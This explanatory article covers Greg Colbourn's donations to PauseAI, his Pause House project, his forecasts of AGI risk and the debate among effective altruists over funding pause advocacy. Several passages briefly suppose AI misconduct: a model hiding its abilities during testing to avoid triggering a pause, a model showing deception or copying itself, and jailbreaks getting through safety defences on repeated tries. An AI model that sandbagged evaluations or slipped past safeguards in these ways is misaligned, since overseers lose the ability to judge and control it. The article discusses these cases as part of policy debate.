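# Greg Colbourn's funding of PauseAI and his call to move effective altruist money to pause advocacy

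## Greg Colbourn, PauseAI and the money he gave

Greg Colbourn founded the EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool, on England's north-west coast, that gives free lodging to people doing altruistic work. Since 2023 he has used money, rooms and extensive public argument to support a worldwide halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly at human level across most kinds of work. He wants other donors to do the same, and he addresses them mainly through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. EA supplies a large part of the money for AI safety. Its biggest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. Colbourn complains that the big funders pay overwhelmingly for technical work on making AI safe, when they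 should be paying for campaigns to stop it.

By a pause, Colbourn means a global and indefinite stop to the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. It would end only with expert consensus that continuing is safe or with a democratic mandate. Pause advocacy means working toward this through protest, lobbying, petitions and public communication. How urgent a pause seems depends largely on p(doom|AGI), the probability of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe if someone builds AGI. In January 2024, Colbourn put his at about 90%. In his later appeals, he also names artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human level, as something to stop.

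Before he funded PauseAI, Colbourn bought a 17-bedroom hotel for £130,000 in Blackpool, where buildings are cheap, because he thought talented people were losing time to menial jobs they took only to get by. He announced it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* (Colbourn, 2018). The hotel has since become a UK charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR).

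Judging by the dates of his forum posts, Colbourn changed direction within a few months. On 30 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, he posted about recruiting the world's best people for alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. On 2 May he argued that doom is the default outcome of AGI, and in October he called a global stop "our only reasonable hope".

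### Two organisations called PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023. It demands an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from that demand because some readers had taken it to mean that the pause would be short. Since 13 February 2024 the group, known as PauseAI Global, has had a legal body, the Dutch foundation Stichting PauseAI. The foundation has charity status for tax purposes and, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, an unpaid board chaired by Meindertsma.

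PauseAI US is a separate American nonprofit with its own accounts, led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had spent years organising for EA at Harvard. Elmore says the groups split because hers lobbies and has to keep closely to American lobbying law. When a donor asked in late 2024 whether to support PauseAI US or PauseAI Global, she recommended her own group and admitted her bias. PauseAI US then had three full-time employees, including a lobbyist, and wanted paid staff to direct volunteers in protests and grassroots lobbying. PauseAI Global had no full-time employees. Meindertsma ran most of it while also running a for-profit company, and preferred to pay volunteers small stipends. Elmore said Global had the larger online community and, at that point, the better website.

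Her description of Global is out of date. By 2026 Global was paying all of PauseAI UK's costs, which Joseph Miller of that chapter put at around £100,000 a year. It was also moving to a federation in which each national chapter becomes a legal entity and raises its own money.

### The gifts, 2023 to 2025

Colbourn's early money went largely to people who had no organisation yet. The best documented case is Elmore, who had left a full-time job to organise for a moratorium. In July 2023 she applied for $85,000 on Manifund, a website where projects ask for charitable funding in public. In her application she mentioned a one-time gift from Colbourn that covered two months of expenses, but she did not give the amount. If it was one of the private donations that let her quit, it was between about $400 and $10,000, the range she recalled in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*.

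On 26 July 2023 Colbourn, who was still running CEEALAR, invited people to apply for free accommodation, food and a stipend there while they worked towards a global moratorium on AGI. One grantee was already doing this work, which could include letter writing, petitions, protests, advertisements or drafting rules such as caps on the size of training runs. Because of charity law, residents could not single out parties or politicians for criticism, and CEEALAR reserved the right to withdraw funding from anyone who went outside its charitable objects. The charity provided this support, so it does not count towards Colbourn's own giving.

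Colbourn also received money for pause advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants on behalf of a few wealthy donors, listed a $30,000 grant under the name "Colbourn AGI Moratorium" (SFF, 2023). The money came from one of those donors, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, through a programme called Lightspeed Grants. The programme also awarded $20,000 to PauseAI and $88,900 to Elmore's moratorium work.

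By his own count, he had given more than $150,000 by 25 January 2024 to people and projects trying to slow AI down. He described most of it as a kind of seed funding for individuals and for projects too new to have official organisations. The total presumably includes Elmore's two months of funding. In December 2023 he had also offered to give away copies of *Uncontrollable*, Darren McKee's book on AI risk.

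Colbourn mentioned the $150,000 in a post proposing a funding circle of four to six people, each of whom would commit about $100,000 or more over 2024. They would discuss opportunities on a monthly video call and in an informal text chat, but give independently, with no pooled fund. To coordinate, he suggested they could use SFF's "S-process", in which participants state how much value each project would create at various levels of funding and an algorithm turns those judgments into a set of grants. Alternatively, members could rank the value of each successive $10,000 to each project. Some coordination would help to avoid "donor chicken", where every donor holds back in the hope that another will pay. He was also open to including people who opposed AI over jobs or copyright, as long as they wanted to fund work that could show results within a year or so.

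At full strength, the circle would have moved $400,000 to $600,000 in a single year. PauseAI Global says everything it did in its first three years cost under $600,000, so the plan was ambitious for the field. No public report shows that the circle ever formed, and a reader later asked under the post whether it had. Colbourn's next large gift, ten months later, came with a new appeal to other wealthy individuals, which suggests he may not have found partners by then.

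Around March 2024, PauseAI began offering its volunteers "MicroGrants" of under €1,000 for things like email-lobbying sessions, videos and message testing. The notice on its Discord chat server lists two backers at €10,000 each: PauseAI itself, using its Lightspeed grant, and a user called Greg_C, who is almost certainly Colbourn. It is unclear how much of his pledge he paid.

Colbourn's largest documented gifts came in November 2024, when he announced that he had donated $180,000 to PauseAI US and PauseAI Global. Manifund's published transactions support this. They show one donation of $90,000 to PauseAI US and one of $85,500 ($90,000 less a 5% fee) to the Global appeal. PauseAI US paid the same fee afterwards, so the two organisations ended up with equal sums, about $171,000 in total.

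Colbourn gave the American half as one Bitcoin. He explained in the comments on PauseAI US's fundraising page that Austin Chen of Manifund had helped him route it there, and that avoiding UK capital gains tax let him give about 32% more. At the time, PauseAI US had funding only to the end of 2024 and was asking for $150,000 to reach the middle of 2025. The appeal closed at $100,000, nine-tenths of it from Colbourn. The organisation's budget was nearly $300,000 a year, most of it for salaries, so his gift covered about three and a half months.

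PauseAI Global's request was more modest. *Help the largest AI activist group grow* sought €42,000 to pay 20 local organisers €2,100 each for a year, the most that a volunteer in the Netherlands can receive tax-free. In return, each would work about eight hours a week and host at least six events a year. Colbourn gave $85,500, well over that goal and again about nine-tenths of the total raised, which was $93,574. He designated his money as general funding, to cover the stipends first and then pay for new staff.

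The $180,000 came ten months after Colbourn had added up his earlier giving, so the two figures do not overlap. Together they bring the cash he has announced to more than $330,000, excluding the MicroGrants pledge. A public ledger records the $180,000, but the evidence for the first $150,000 is mostly his own account.

Colbourn then announced that he would soon step down as executive director of CEEALAR after nearly seven years, to put more effort into slowing, pausing or stopping AGI. He would stay on as a trustee. The charity has large backers of its own. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $646,000 for it from Tallinn and listed a further $239,000 alongside.

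His next project was a second house, next door to CEEALAR. On 13 October 2025, in *Pause House, Blackpool*, Colbourn (2025) offered free accommodation and vegan food there to people who would spend at least 20 hours a week campaigning for a pause or raising public awareness of the risk. Residents who need it also get £50 a week, while those with an income pay roughly cost price, £20 a day. The house has 12 bedrooms, a meeting room and a large communal space for work and events.

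Colbourn suggested filling the 20 hours with work such as briefing politicians and journalists, clipping videos for social media, handing out flyers on the promenade and setting up local meetings aimed at political action. One comment under the announcement, apparently from a resident, praises the shared facilities and the experience available next door.

Colbourn has not said what Pause House costs him in total, but his prices suggest a rough upper limit of just under £119,000 a year, assuming twelve residents at £20 a day, all drawing the stipend. For that he would get at least 240 hours of campaigning a week, equivalent to six full-time workers at about £20,000 each. Empty rooms or paying guests would lower the cost, and the estimate excludes the building.

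### His share of PauseAI's income

Colbourn's $90,000 in Bitcoin would be 31% of PauseAI US's 2024 revenue, if the group booked it that year. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI — annual-revenue*, an online reference entry that draws on the group's tax filing, lists that revenue as $288,319.

Colbourn's share of PauseAI Global's income is smaller. Longterm Wiki also reports, second-hand, that the Dutch foundation had received €715,000 in donations by December 2025. His $85,500 was worth about €81,000 at late-2024 exchange rates, or about a ninth of that total. A good part of Global's growth after his gift came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funds work on the dangers of advanced AI. FLI's 2025 grant let PauseAI advertise four paid posts, including a policy director and leads for the British and French chapters.

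The main gifts and grants to Global on public record are these, in the currency of each source:

| Date | Donor | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $20,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| About March 2024 | Greg Colbourn, pledge for MicroGrants | €10,000 | PauseAI |
| November 2024 | Greg Colbourn | $85,500 after the fee | Manifund |
| September 2025 | Future of Life Institute | announced without a sum | PauseAI |
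| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,017,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz, through SFF | $480,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

PauseAI US has a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, separate from the money that went to Global. The institute published the grant on 12 May 2026 in *PauseAI US* (2026).

The SFF recommendations of 2026 total about $1.5 million, far more than anything before them and more than seventeen times what PauseAI Global received from Colbourn in November 2024. One of the two donors, Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook, and his fortune also funds Good Ventures. PauseAI Global needed the money, having warned during 2026 that its funds would last only until October.

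## Colbourn's case for moving money to pause advocacy

Colbourn has made his case mostly on the EA Forum, partly in posts and partly in long exchanges underneath them. It has six steps. Four are claims about AI:

1. AGI is near. In October 2023 he expected it within zero to five years.
2. If anyone builds it, the probability of doom is about 90%.
3. Safety research cannot finish in time to change that.
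4. A global stop to frontier development is therefore the only reasonable hope.

The other two are about giving:

5. Funders spend far too little on campaigning for a stop.
6. The next dollar should therefore go to pause advocacy ahead of more safety research.

Colbourn's claims about AI give donors a reason to fund pause advocacy only if extra money makes a stop more likely, and he argues for this only briefly. He says that the public already supports a pause and needs to be spurred to act, and that loud calls for a moratorium would slow the race somewhat even if no moratorium followed.

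### How soon AGI might come

In May 2023 Colbourn wrote that AGI was "basically here" and that the world might have only months to impose limits on computing power and data. He imagined enthusiasts adding planning software and plug-ins to the next generation of models, creating a system that would build its own successor within weeks. That successor would then build another within days. A reader on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk, looked up two of the papers he had linked. One used GPT-4 to search for better neural network designs, but only on small image datasets and with gains similar to those from other search methods. The other paired GPT-4 with a conventional planning program on puzzles such as rearranging blocks. Colbourn replied that the danger was what people might do with such methods a few months later. Several generations of models have since come out without the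 runaway he described, so the reader's caution looks right.

By October 2023, Colbourn had a better argument and a longer window of five years, ending in October 2028. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) multiplied two trends. The computing power used to train leading models was growing 4.2 times a year, and better algorithms made it 2.5 times as effective each year, for a combined factor of 10.5. Starting from about 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2022, that gives the equivalent of 10²⁸ in 2025 and 10³¹ in 2028, a range he thought was probably enough for AGI. The multiplication is correct, but his belief that this much computation is enough rests on extrapolated test scores and on estimates from an earlier forecasting report. John Halstead cited a survey in a comment in which researchers in language processing doubted that scaling would be enough. Colbourn replied that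 the survey dated from mid-2022, before GPT-4. Its age weakens it as evidence against him but adds little support for his view.

In January 2026, Colbourn proposed in *AI Risk timelines* that the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligent AI should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of existing. Most people quote the median, the date by which the chance is 50%. He first suggested using the 10% date in 2022 in *AGI x-risk timelines*, where he treated a 10% chance within ten years as crunch time. By 2026, he put a 10% chance on AGI arriving that year. The reasoning is sensible for anyone who thinks AGI would be very dangerous, because a treaty that arrives at the median date has an even chance of arriving too late.

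The figure came from a combined forecast based on Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, sites where people post predictions or bet on them. Colbourn stressed that it did not come from the EA community. A commenter called fergusq objected that the forecasts were about the wrong thing. One of the Metaculus questions, on "weak AGI", is when a single system will pass a version of the Turing test, interpret a set of ambiguous sentences, do well in SAT mathematics and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A developer could train one network on those four tasks without making anything dangerous. Colbourn conceded this, but noted that nobody seemed to be training such a network. He also amended his post to add a missing step in the argument, that AGI would automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. He would prefer to test whether AI can do AI research as well as the best company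 staff, though he fears that by the time a system passed, it would be too late to act.

The 10% rule is awkward for donors because money given in January 2026 could hardly bring about a worldwide treaty by December. If the early forecast came true, the gift would probably have come too late, so most of its value lies in the years after the deadline Colbourn chose.

### Where the 90% comes from

In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (April 2023), Colbourn asked people who put the risk at 1–10% what they expected to happen in the other 90–99% of cases. The answers did not satisfy him. In May he set out his own view in *P(doom|AGI) is high* and offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the risk is 10% or less.

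Colbourn names four unsolved problems. Outer alignment means specifying a goal that people would really want an AI system to pursue, and inner alignment means ensuring that training produces a system with that goal. Misuse means people directing a capable system to do harm. Multi-agent coordination concerns conflict among many AI systems and the people who run them. He calls the problems disjunctive, meaning that failure at any one of them is enough for doom.

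Under that set-up, if the four problems are independent and equally likely to be solved, a 56% chance of solving each gives only a 10% chance of solving all four, since 0.56⁴ is about 0.10. A 90% chance of solving all four would require about a 97% chance on each. Colbourn does not do this calculation, and his own view is bleaker. He attributes nearly all of his remaining 10% to exotic possibilities, such as the world being a simulation, and almost none of it to success at alignment.

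He also thinks the solutions have to be watertight. One defence stopped about 90% of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Colbourn pointed out that a terrorist would be willing to try ten times. If the tries were independent, the terrorist would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

A reader of *P(doom|AGI) is high* pointed Colbourn to a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk at 10% or lower, as did many of the report's reviewers. Colbourn objected that Carlsmith assumes people will be fine by default and then lists the things that all have to go wrong, whereas he himself lists the things that all have to go right. The product of enough probabilities is small in both cases, so a good part of the gap between 10% and 90% comes from which list one starts with.

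The reader then asked for an argument for why failure on each of the four problems would probably be fatal even if the other three went well. Colbourn replied that obviously nobody had come close to solving any of them, which doesn't answer the question. People can leave a problem unsolved, or solve it imperfectly, without everyone dying. His case depends mainly on his claim that any flaw in the defences against superhuman AI would lead to doom. Elsewhere he gives some reasons for this: the gap in power would be enormous, an AI running at high speed would have a great deal of time in which to have accidents, and the first such system might leave no rivals to check it. These reasons make the claim plausible, but they don't support a specific probability.

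Isaac Dunn, commenting on the October post, said that Colbourn came across as overconfident, which hurt his case, and that his arguments did not convince people who lacked his intuitions. Colbourn said he was crying out for convincing arguments against him. In April 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that neither side had the kind of arguments he wanted. Ngo wrote that Colbourn's line about doom flowing through the tiniest crack was a vague intuition, as were the hopes that AIs will help with many tasks or that people will get more scared over time. Colbourn thought it should be possible to formalise his version. Ngo replied that nobody had come close, and that the obvious explanation was that nobody could. The lack of a formal argument is a serious problem for Colbourn's 90% estimate, and also for anyone who confidently dismisses the risk, since low estimates have no better derivation.

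### From 90% to 50%

In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, in January 2024, Colbourn's overall estimate of doom was lower, at about 50% by 2030, because he saw a decent chance of a stop. Combined with the 90%, this implies that he gave AGI about a 56% chance of arriving by then (0.50 divided by 0.90) and a 44% chance of not arriving, mainly because the world would have stopped it. He did not explain how he reached this very hopeful view of a stop, although it matters as much to a donor as the 90% does. If a stop were nearly hopeless, paying for campaigns would make little sense even at his level of risk.

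Colbourn has also bet on his view. In June 2024 Vasco Grilo, who puts the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI under an agreement with him. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses. In the comments on Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn put his odds of doom at 50% in one place and "maybe 60%" in another. Some commenters thought an ordinary loan would have been cheaper. Colbourn replied that he wanted to show how serious he was, and that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than double the sum in 2028. He also expected his investments to more than double in the meantime if the world survived. Because he had these other reasons to take the bet, it is rather poor evidence of his exact probability,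 though it is good evidence that he is sincere.

He still held the view in 2026, when the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $250 on similar terms. According to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Colbourn owes $500 plus inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

### What the stop is for, and how it would hold

While drafting his October post, Colbourn changed "indefinite global pause" to "stop", with development restarting when it is safe, because he found that clearer. The stop could begin in one country or with partial rules, as long as the aim remained global. It could end while experts still put the risk at 1% or 10% if there were a democratic mandate to accept that risk, ideally through a worldwide referendum. If experts instead reached a consensus on safety, development would resume slowly, with tests along the way.

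Colbourn wants a pause partly to give alignment research time to catch up. He thinks researchers could do at least five years of useful work on the models that existed in 2023. In May of that year he said the world needed a Manhattan Project for alignment as well as a pause. He has backed an alignment project on Manifund because he found it useful for illustrating that there are basically no viable plans for avoiding doom if AGI comes soon. He objects to doing alignment research on the assumption that it will be finished before AGI arrives. He is not sure it can ever be finished, since controlling a superintelligence may be impossible, and he thinks an accepted proof of that could help secure a moratorium.

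Hubinger, an alignment researcher who puts the risk at around 80%, called global stops basically unworkable and preferred rules that make companies pause at set danger levels. A commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses*, another EA Forum post, argued that enforcing a permanent moratorium requires either ending scientific progress in general or constantly surveilling everyone and every computer, because building AGI gets easier as hardware and algorithms improve. Colbourn answers that governments can control hardware research too, and can treat AI chips like uranium and large clusters of them like enriched uranium. He also expects enforcement to rely largely on a taboo, as he says it does with human cloning, which nobody does even without a police state to prevent it.

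Robi Rahman replied that there is no black market in cloning because hardly anyone would gain from it, whereas after 40 years of hardware improvements anyone could get rich by training an AGI on a gaming laptop. Colbourn answered that nobody would get rich, because the builder would lose control of the system first. But people who expect AGI to be fatal already have a reason not to build it, so a taboo has to restrain those who don't. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still sees a 90% chance of a fortune, so Colbourn's answer doesn't remove Rahman's objection for them.

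Chris Leong doubted that anyone could create such a taboo within a very few years. Colbourn replied that on short timelines regulators need to deal only with the leading companies and massive data centres, and the taboo need not take hold until later. That is reasonable for the early years of a stop, but an indefinite stop would eventually need the taboo.

### What he asks of people

In January 2024, Colbourn wrote that AI safety in general already had many dedicated funds and that far more of any additional money should go to slowing AI down. More recently, he wrote that grantmakers in AI safety were "woefully underinvesting" in work on a pause. He has also stopped calling himself an effective altruist because of what he sees as the movement's support for Anthropic. PauseAI Global's small budget makes his claim that this work is neglected credible, but it does not by itself show that a larger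 budget would achieve more.

He made most of his requests in May 2023. He planned to sell a significant fraction of his own assets over the next year or two, and asked people who were earning or investing so they could give later to consider doing the same. Both follow from his timelines, since money that becomes available after AGI arrives can't help prevent it.

Colbourn wrote that people just starting out in alignment should switch to advocacy unless they were geniuses or had a significant new insight, because they would not have time to become useful. He wanted established alignment researchers to speak about the danger in public and put their names to calls for a pause. He also wanted people with technical skills to draft regulations, as he knew of basically one paper on the subject. He thought everyone else in EA should go all out for a pause and then return to what they had been doing.

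Colbourn urged them all to drop hedging language, work faster and be less exacting. A reader on LessWrong warned against "flailing", meaning that people in a hurry might spread bad arguments or polarise the issue. Colbourn replied that things were already very bad and that no group of activists could do as much harm as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if that is true, careless campaigning could still do harm, and Colbourn himself had told readers to keep the downside risks in mind.

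### If the risk is 10%

Halstead suggested that Colbourn drop the 90% figure. AI researchers in one survey put the risk from rogue AI at 5%, and in a forecasting tournament specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and professional forecasters put it at 0.38%. Halstead thought the argument would hold even at 1%, a figure unlikely to upset many people. Colbourn agreed that it might, but said that people were not acting as if it did, even in EA, where he guessed the average estimate was nearer 10%. He preferred to say what he believed. He also distrusted the low figures, some of which came from before GPT-4, and compared deferring to them with Britain's slow response to Covid.

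Some of the steps in Colbourn's argument don't change if the risk of doom from AGI is 10% rather than 90%. The date of AGI does not depend on how dangerous it is, and neither does the amount that funders spend on campaigns. The case for public consent also remains strong, because a 10% risk to eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths, and Colbourn thinks it outrageous for a few companies to impose such a gamble. In January 2026, Marcus Abramovitch told Colbourn that he put the chance of AGI that year and the chance of doom given AGI each below 10%, which together imply less than a 1% chance of doom from AGI that year. Abramovitch still ranked AI risk among the most important things to work on.

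If there is a 90% chance that AGI turns out well, then alignment probably succeeds or proves easier than Colbourn fears, and his claims that research cannot finish in time and that only a stop can help are wrong. A stop becomes one option among several, and its downsides matter more. The commenter riceissa, who agreed with most of the October post, pointed out that if a pause is very long, people alive today might die of old age and only their descendants would benefit from AGI. Colbourn suggested pausing for a few years or a decade, which is much milder than an indefinite stop. He also said that ageing would be basically solved within about that time anyway, which is a very optimistic forecast.

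Where the next dollar should go needs a separate argument. If extra research could cut the chance of doom given AGI by a tenth, it would remove nine percentage points from a 90% risk and one from a 10% risk. But a stop would also avert one-ninth as much risk at 10% as at 90%, so the lower figure does not by itself favour either kind of spending. The choice depends on whether research can achieve that reduction at all. Colbourn, who puts the risk at 90%, believes it can't in the time left, whereas most people who put it at 10% have some confidence in alignment. They could still prefer pause advocacy because it has so little money, but they would want to know how much a further $100,000 raises the chance of a stop, and Colbourn's posts on the risk contain no estimate of that.

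## How effective altruist donors and grantmakers answered

Colbourn aimed his appeals at donors and grantmakers, but most of the people who replied to him directly were researchers and other readers of the EA Forum. The big funders decided on applications from PauseAI and PauseAI US, and no public record connects those decisions to his appeals. The decisions are therefore much better evidence of how funders saw the two organisations than of what they thought of his argument.

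### A stop as the wrong aim

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, called global stops unworkable. He shared much of Colbourn's pessimism and thought AGI might well come soon, but he wanted governments to enforce responsible scaling policies (RSPs) instead of a stop. In an RSP, a developer commits to add safeguards or stop when its models reach set levels of dangerous ability.

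Another reader asked what would happen if one company's model showed signs of deception, or of copying itself, while three to ten rivals were only months behind. Hubinger answered that the leading company would have to stop until it could demonstrate that it understood the model well enough to continue. If it succeeded, it would keep its lead until the next threshold, where it would have to demonstrate more. Otherwise, its rivals would catch up and get stuck at the same point. That could produce an industry-wide pause without a treaty, if every serious competitor is under the same rules and the tests detect the danger in time.

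Hubinger was not worried about the models of 2023 or their immediate successors. He expected at least another hundredfold increase in scale before the world was in danger, and wanted the law in place by then. Colbourn replied that this was only a couple of years away. At the growth rates in Colbourn's October post, a hundredfold increase would take about two years if better algorithms count and a little over three on computing power alone, so the two men had similar deadlines in mind.

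Hubinger and Colbourn differed on what governments would accept. Hubinger thought governments would be easier to persuade of clear technical criteria than of a stop, and that the best first step was to press companies to publish good RSPs that governments could build on. Colbourn believed governments that properly understood the risk could agree to an unconditional pause. He considered RSPs close to "safetywashing", a way of making business as usual look safe. When he suggested that Anthropic was trading safety for a few tens of billions in profit, Hubinger called this bad faith and said the real trade-off was the probability of success. Colbourn apologised and said he had meant the companies, not Hubinger.

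The reader who questioned Hubinger had warned that some companies would never adopt an RSP, and that competition would make it hard for any of them to pause for more than a few months. Events since then have matched that warning better than Hubinger's hopes. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed a letter criticising Google DeepMind for violating voluntary safety commitments (Miller, *One year of PauseAI UK*, 2026). The company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, though it did for Gemini 3 Pro a few months later. According to The Next Web, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe.

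Legal enforcement has also come slowly. In February 2026 Brando Benifei, a main architect of the European Union's AI Act, was still suggesting that its code of practice could be extended to restrict development beyond set capability levels. Colbourn was right to distrust promises that companies could withdraw, but a law with fixed thresholds would bind them whatever they had promised. No government has agreed to his unconditional pause either.

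Another alignment researcher made a fuller case for waiting in an EA Forum debate on pausing in September 2023. Under a conditional pause, regulators might stop a developer once its system could do 80% of the tasks needed to replicate on its own, with 80% reliability. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study during the pause, and the evidence of danger would be clearer. Companies would also resist less, because they wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. But a model could avoid triggering the pause by hiding its abilities during testing.

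The same researcher thought a permanent global halt alongside one tightly controlled government project might be the best outcome, but set it aside as unrealistic.

In the same debate, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably do net harm. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought such a ban would probably need a global police state to last. He estimated that developers would eventually be able to train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computation halves every two or three years, so even a ban that made chips eleven times more expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Colbourn's proposal to restrict hardware research as well would slow this fall in prices, and the advocate of a conditional pause also thought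 it would be much easier than policing the whole world.

Barnett later gave numbers for when he would change his mind. He would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, because it would also delay cures and prosperity. If it cut the risk by ten points, he might loudly advocate for PauseAI. Among people alive today, the smaller cut would save an expected 80,000 lives and the larger one 800 million. About 300 million people die in five years, so even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a cut of just under four points would justify the delay. Colbourn called this the crux and said a pause would achieve at least ten points, but neither he nor Barnett gave a derivation for his figure.

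### Campaigns that could spoil later ones

In 2023, commenting on a transcript about AI safety funding, Colbourn wrote that funders should lower their bar and worry less about downside risks, since there might be only months left to secure a moratorium. Another forum user replied that a funder's caution should depend on what the grantee might do. The user said that experts drawing up specific, achievable and verifiable safety standards could do a lot of good, but a loud campaign with vague or unachievable demands could stir up opposition that would damage later, better efforts. Colbourn asked how much later those efforts would come.

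His question matters because a campaign can't do more harm to existing policy work than that work is worth. Suppose a grantmaker thinks the existing work has a 30% chance of averting a catastrophe, and that a clumsy campaign would cut this to 27%. The campaign is then worth funding only if it also raises the chance by more than three percentage points. If the grantmaker gives the existing work a 1% chance, the campaign can reduce it by at most one point. The forum user thought projects on standards and control of computing power were on track to be quite good, whereas Colbourn expected them to arrive too late, so they would have disagreed about how much good a campaign must do to deserve funding even if they had agreed about the campaign.

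A later forum discussion collected criticisms of PauseAI itself. Marcus Abramovitch preferred registries of models and chips, compulsory safety testing and better security, which he thought would slow AI down and have other benefits. He called the group's protests juvenile. He first said that protesters had called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil, then corrected himself, saying that in the video he had found, they called Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "reckless" and chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral "suck". Ben West, another forum user, found this pretty tame for a protest, and it is weak evidence that the group damages anyone's reputation.

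Another critic blamed PauseAI for an abysmal press release that turned out to come from Stop AI, a separate group. Elmore says she had removed Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. The mistake shows how easily one campaign group can be blamed for another's behaviour.

The criticism of PauseAI's political skill is stronger. An anonymous critic argued that experience and relationships are extremely important in Washington, and that two well-connected professionals would be a better use of money than a group of junior staff. PauseAI US's lobbyist, Felix De Simone, had worked on state environmental campaigns and spoken to 16 congressional offices by late 2024. He reported that many offices had not yet heard of the risk of losing control of AI, so even a fairly junior lobbyist could be the first to explain it. Colbourn said he would welcome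 a more experienced organisation, but that it was hard to find experienced people willing to commit fully to pushing for a pause.

Matrice Jacobine objected to PauseAI's attempt to unite everyone who opposes AI, including people angry about copyright. Such a coalition might win rules on image generators that do nothing to prevent extinction, or rules that entrench the largest companies. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, adds that people join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and feel betrayed if the demands later change. This is a problem because the best AI policy may change quickly.

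PauseAI's leaders take this danger seriously. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe a federation whose chapters agree to a common message and can lose the right to use the name. One commenter relayed the worry that skilled political operators would still capture the movement. AI companies might, for instance, set up a sham safety consortium that banned everyone else's research. Da Rui and Fournes's side replied that a clear demand and a well-organised membership make capture harder. However, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join there are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, so the leaders will have to keep working to hold the message together.

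Later in 2026 PauseAI broke with the leadership of PauseAI US over hostile campaigning. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026) endorses pointing out harmful actions but condemns attacks on people's character. According to one commenter's summary, Elmore defends confrontation on the grounds that polite criticism is too easy to ignore and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the name. Others thought PauseAI had gone too far, because the public needs to judge whether the people building AI are trustworthy.

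Colbourn gave the two groups equal sums in 2024. A donor who wanted to follow his example now would have to choose between their two styles of campaigning, or fund both knowing that one group has publicly disowned the other's leaders.

### Readers and donors who agreed

When Colbourn announced the $180,000, one reader disagreed with PauseAI and the beliefs behind it but commended him for taking his beliefs seriously and giving significant amounts, which the reader thought had become rare in EA. Another thought pause advocacy was probably the most neglected safety work at the margin but rejected Colbourn's claim that it was "pretty much the only way" to survive the next five to ten years. Colbourn conceded that he had been "too hyperbolic for the EA Forum" but still gave the claim about an 80% chance of being true, with the other 20% for longer timelines or dumb luck. The second reader's position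 is more useful to donors because it supports giving to PauseAI without requiring them to give up on everything else.

Michael Dickens, who publishes long reviews of his donation decisions, separately reached a similar conclusion. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, he argued that there was a disturbingly high chance that researchers would not solve alignment before superintelligence arrived, and that policy work looked more promising. He gave to both PauseAI groups that year, mostly to PauseAI US. A commenter on the piece told him that donations to PauseAI US did more harm than good, and that he should at least choose PauseAI Global, whose leaders had corrected some overconfident claims after a conversation.

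A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) put the chance of doom at around 50% and called pause advocacy the "least-bad plan". He didn't expect pause advocacy, milder regulation or alignment research to work, and admitted he had no strong argument for ranking pause advocacy first. He had become more confident that a pause was the right goal, partly because it would also give people more time to address problems other than misalignment, such as misuse and the treatment of animals.

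Dickens had also come to think that PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns might be its most important work, and he counted its protests' failure to gain traction slightly against it. In May 2025 the group had organised letters asking Congress not to impose a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. Dickens therefore gives donors a reason to fund the group even if they doubt that a global stop will ever happen, because the same volunteers can defend weaker rules.

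One EA Forum writer became more supportive of the pause movement after attending its training conference and finding its strategy and messaging more reasonable than expected (*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*).

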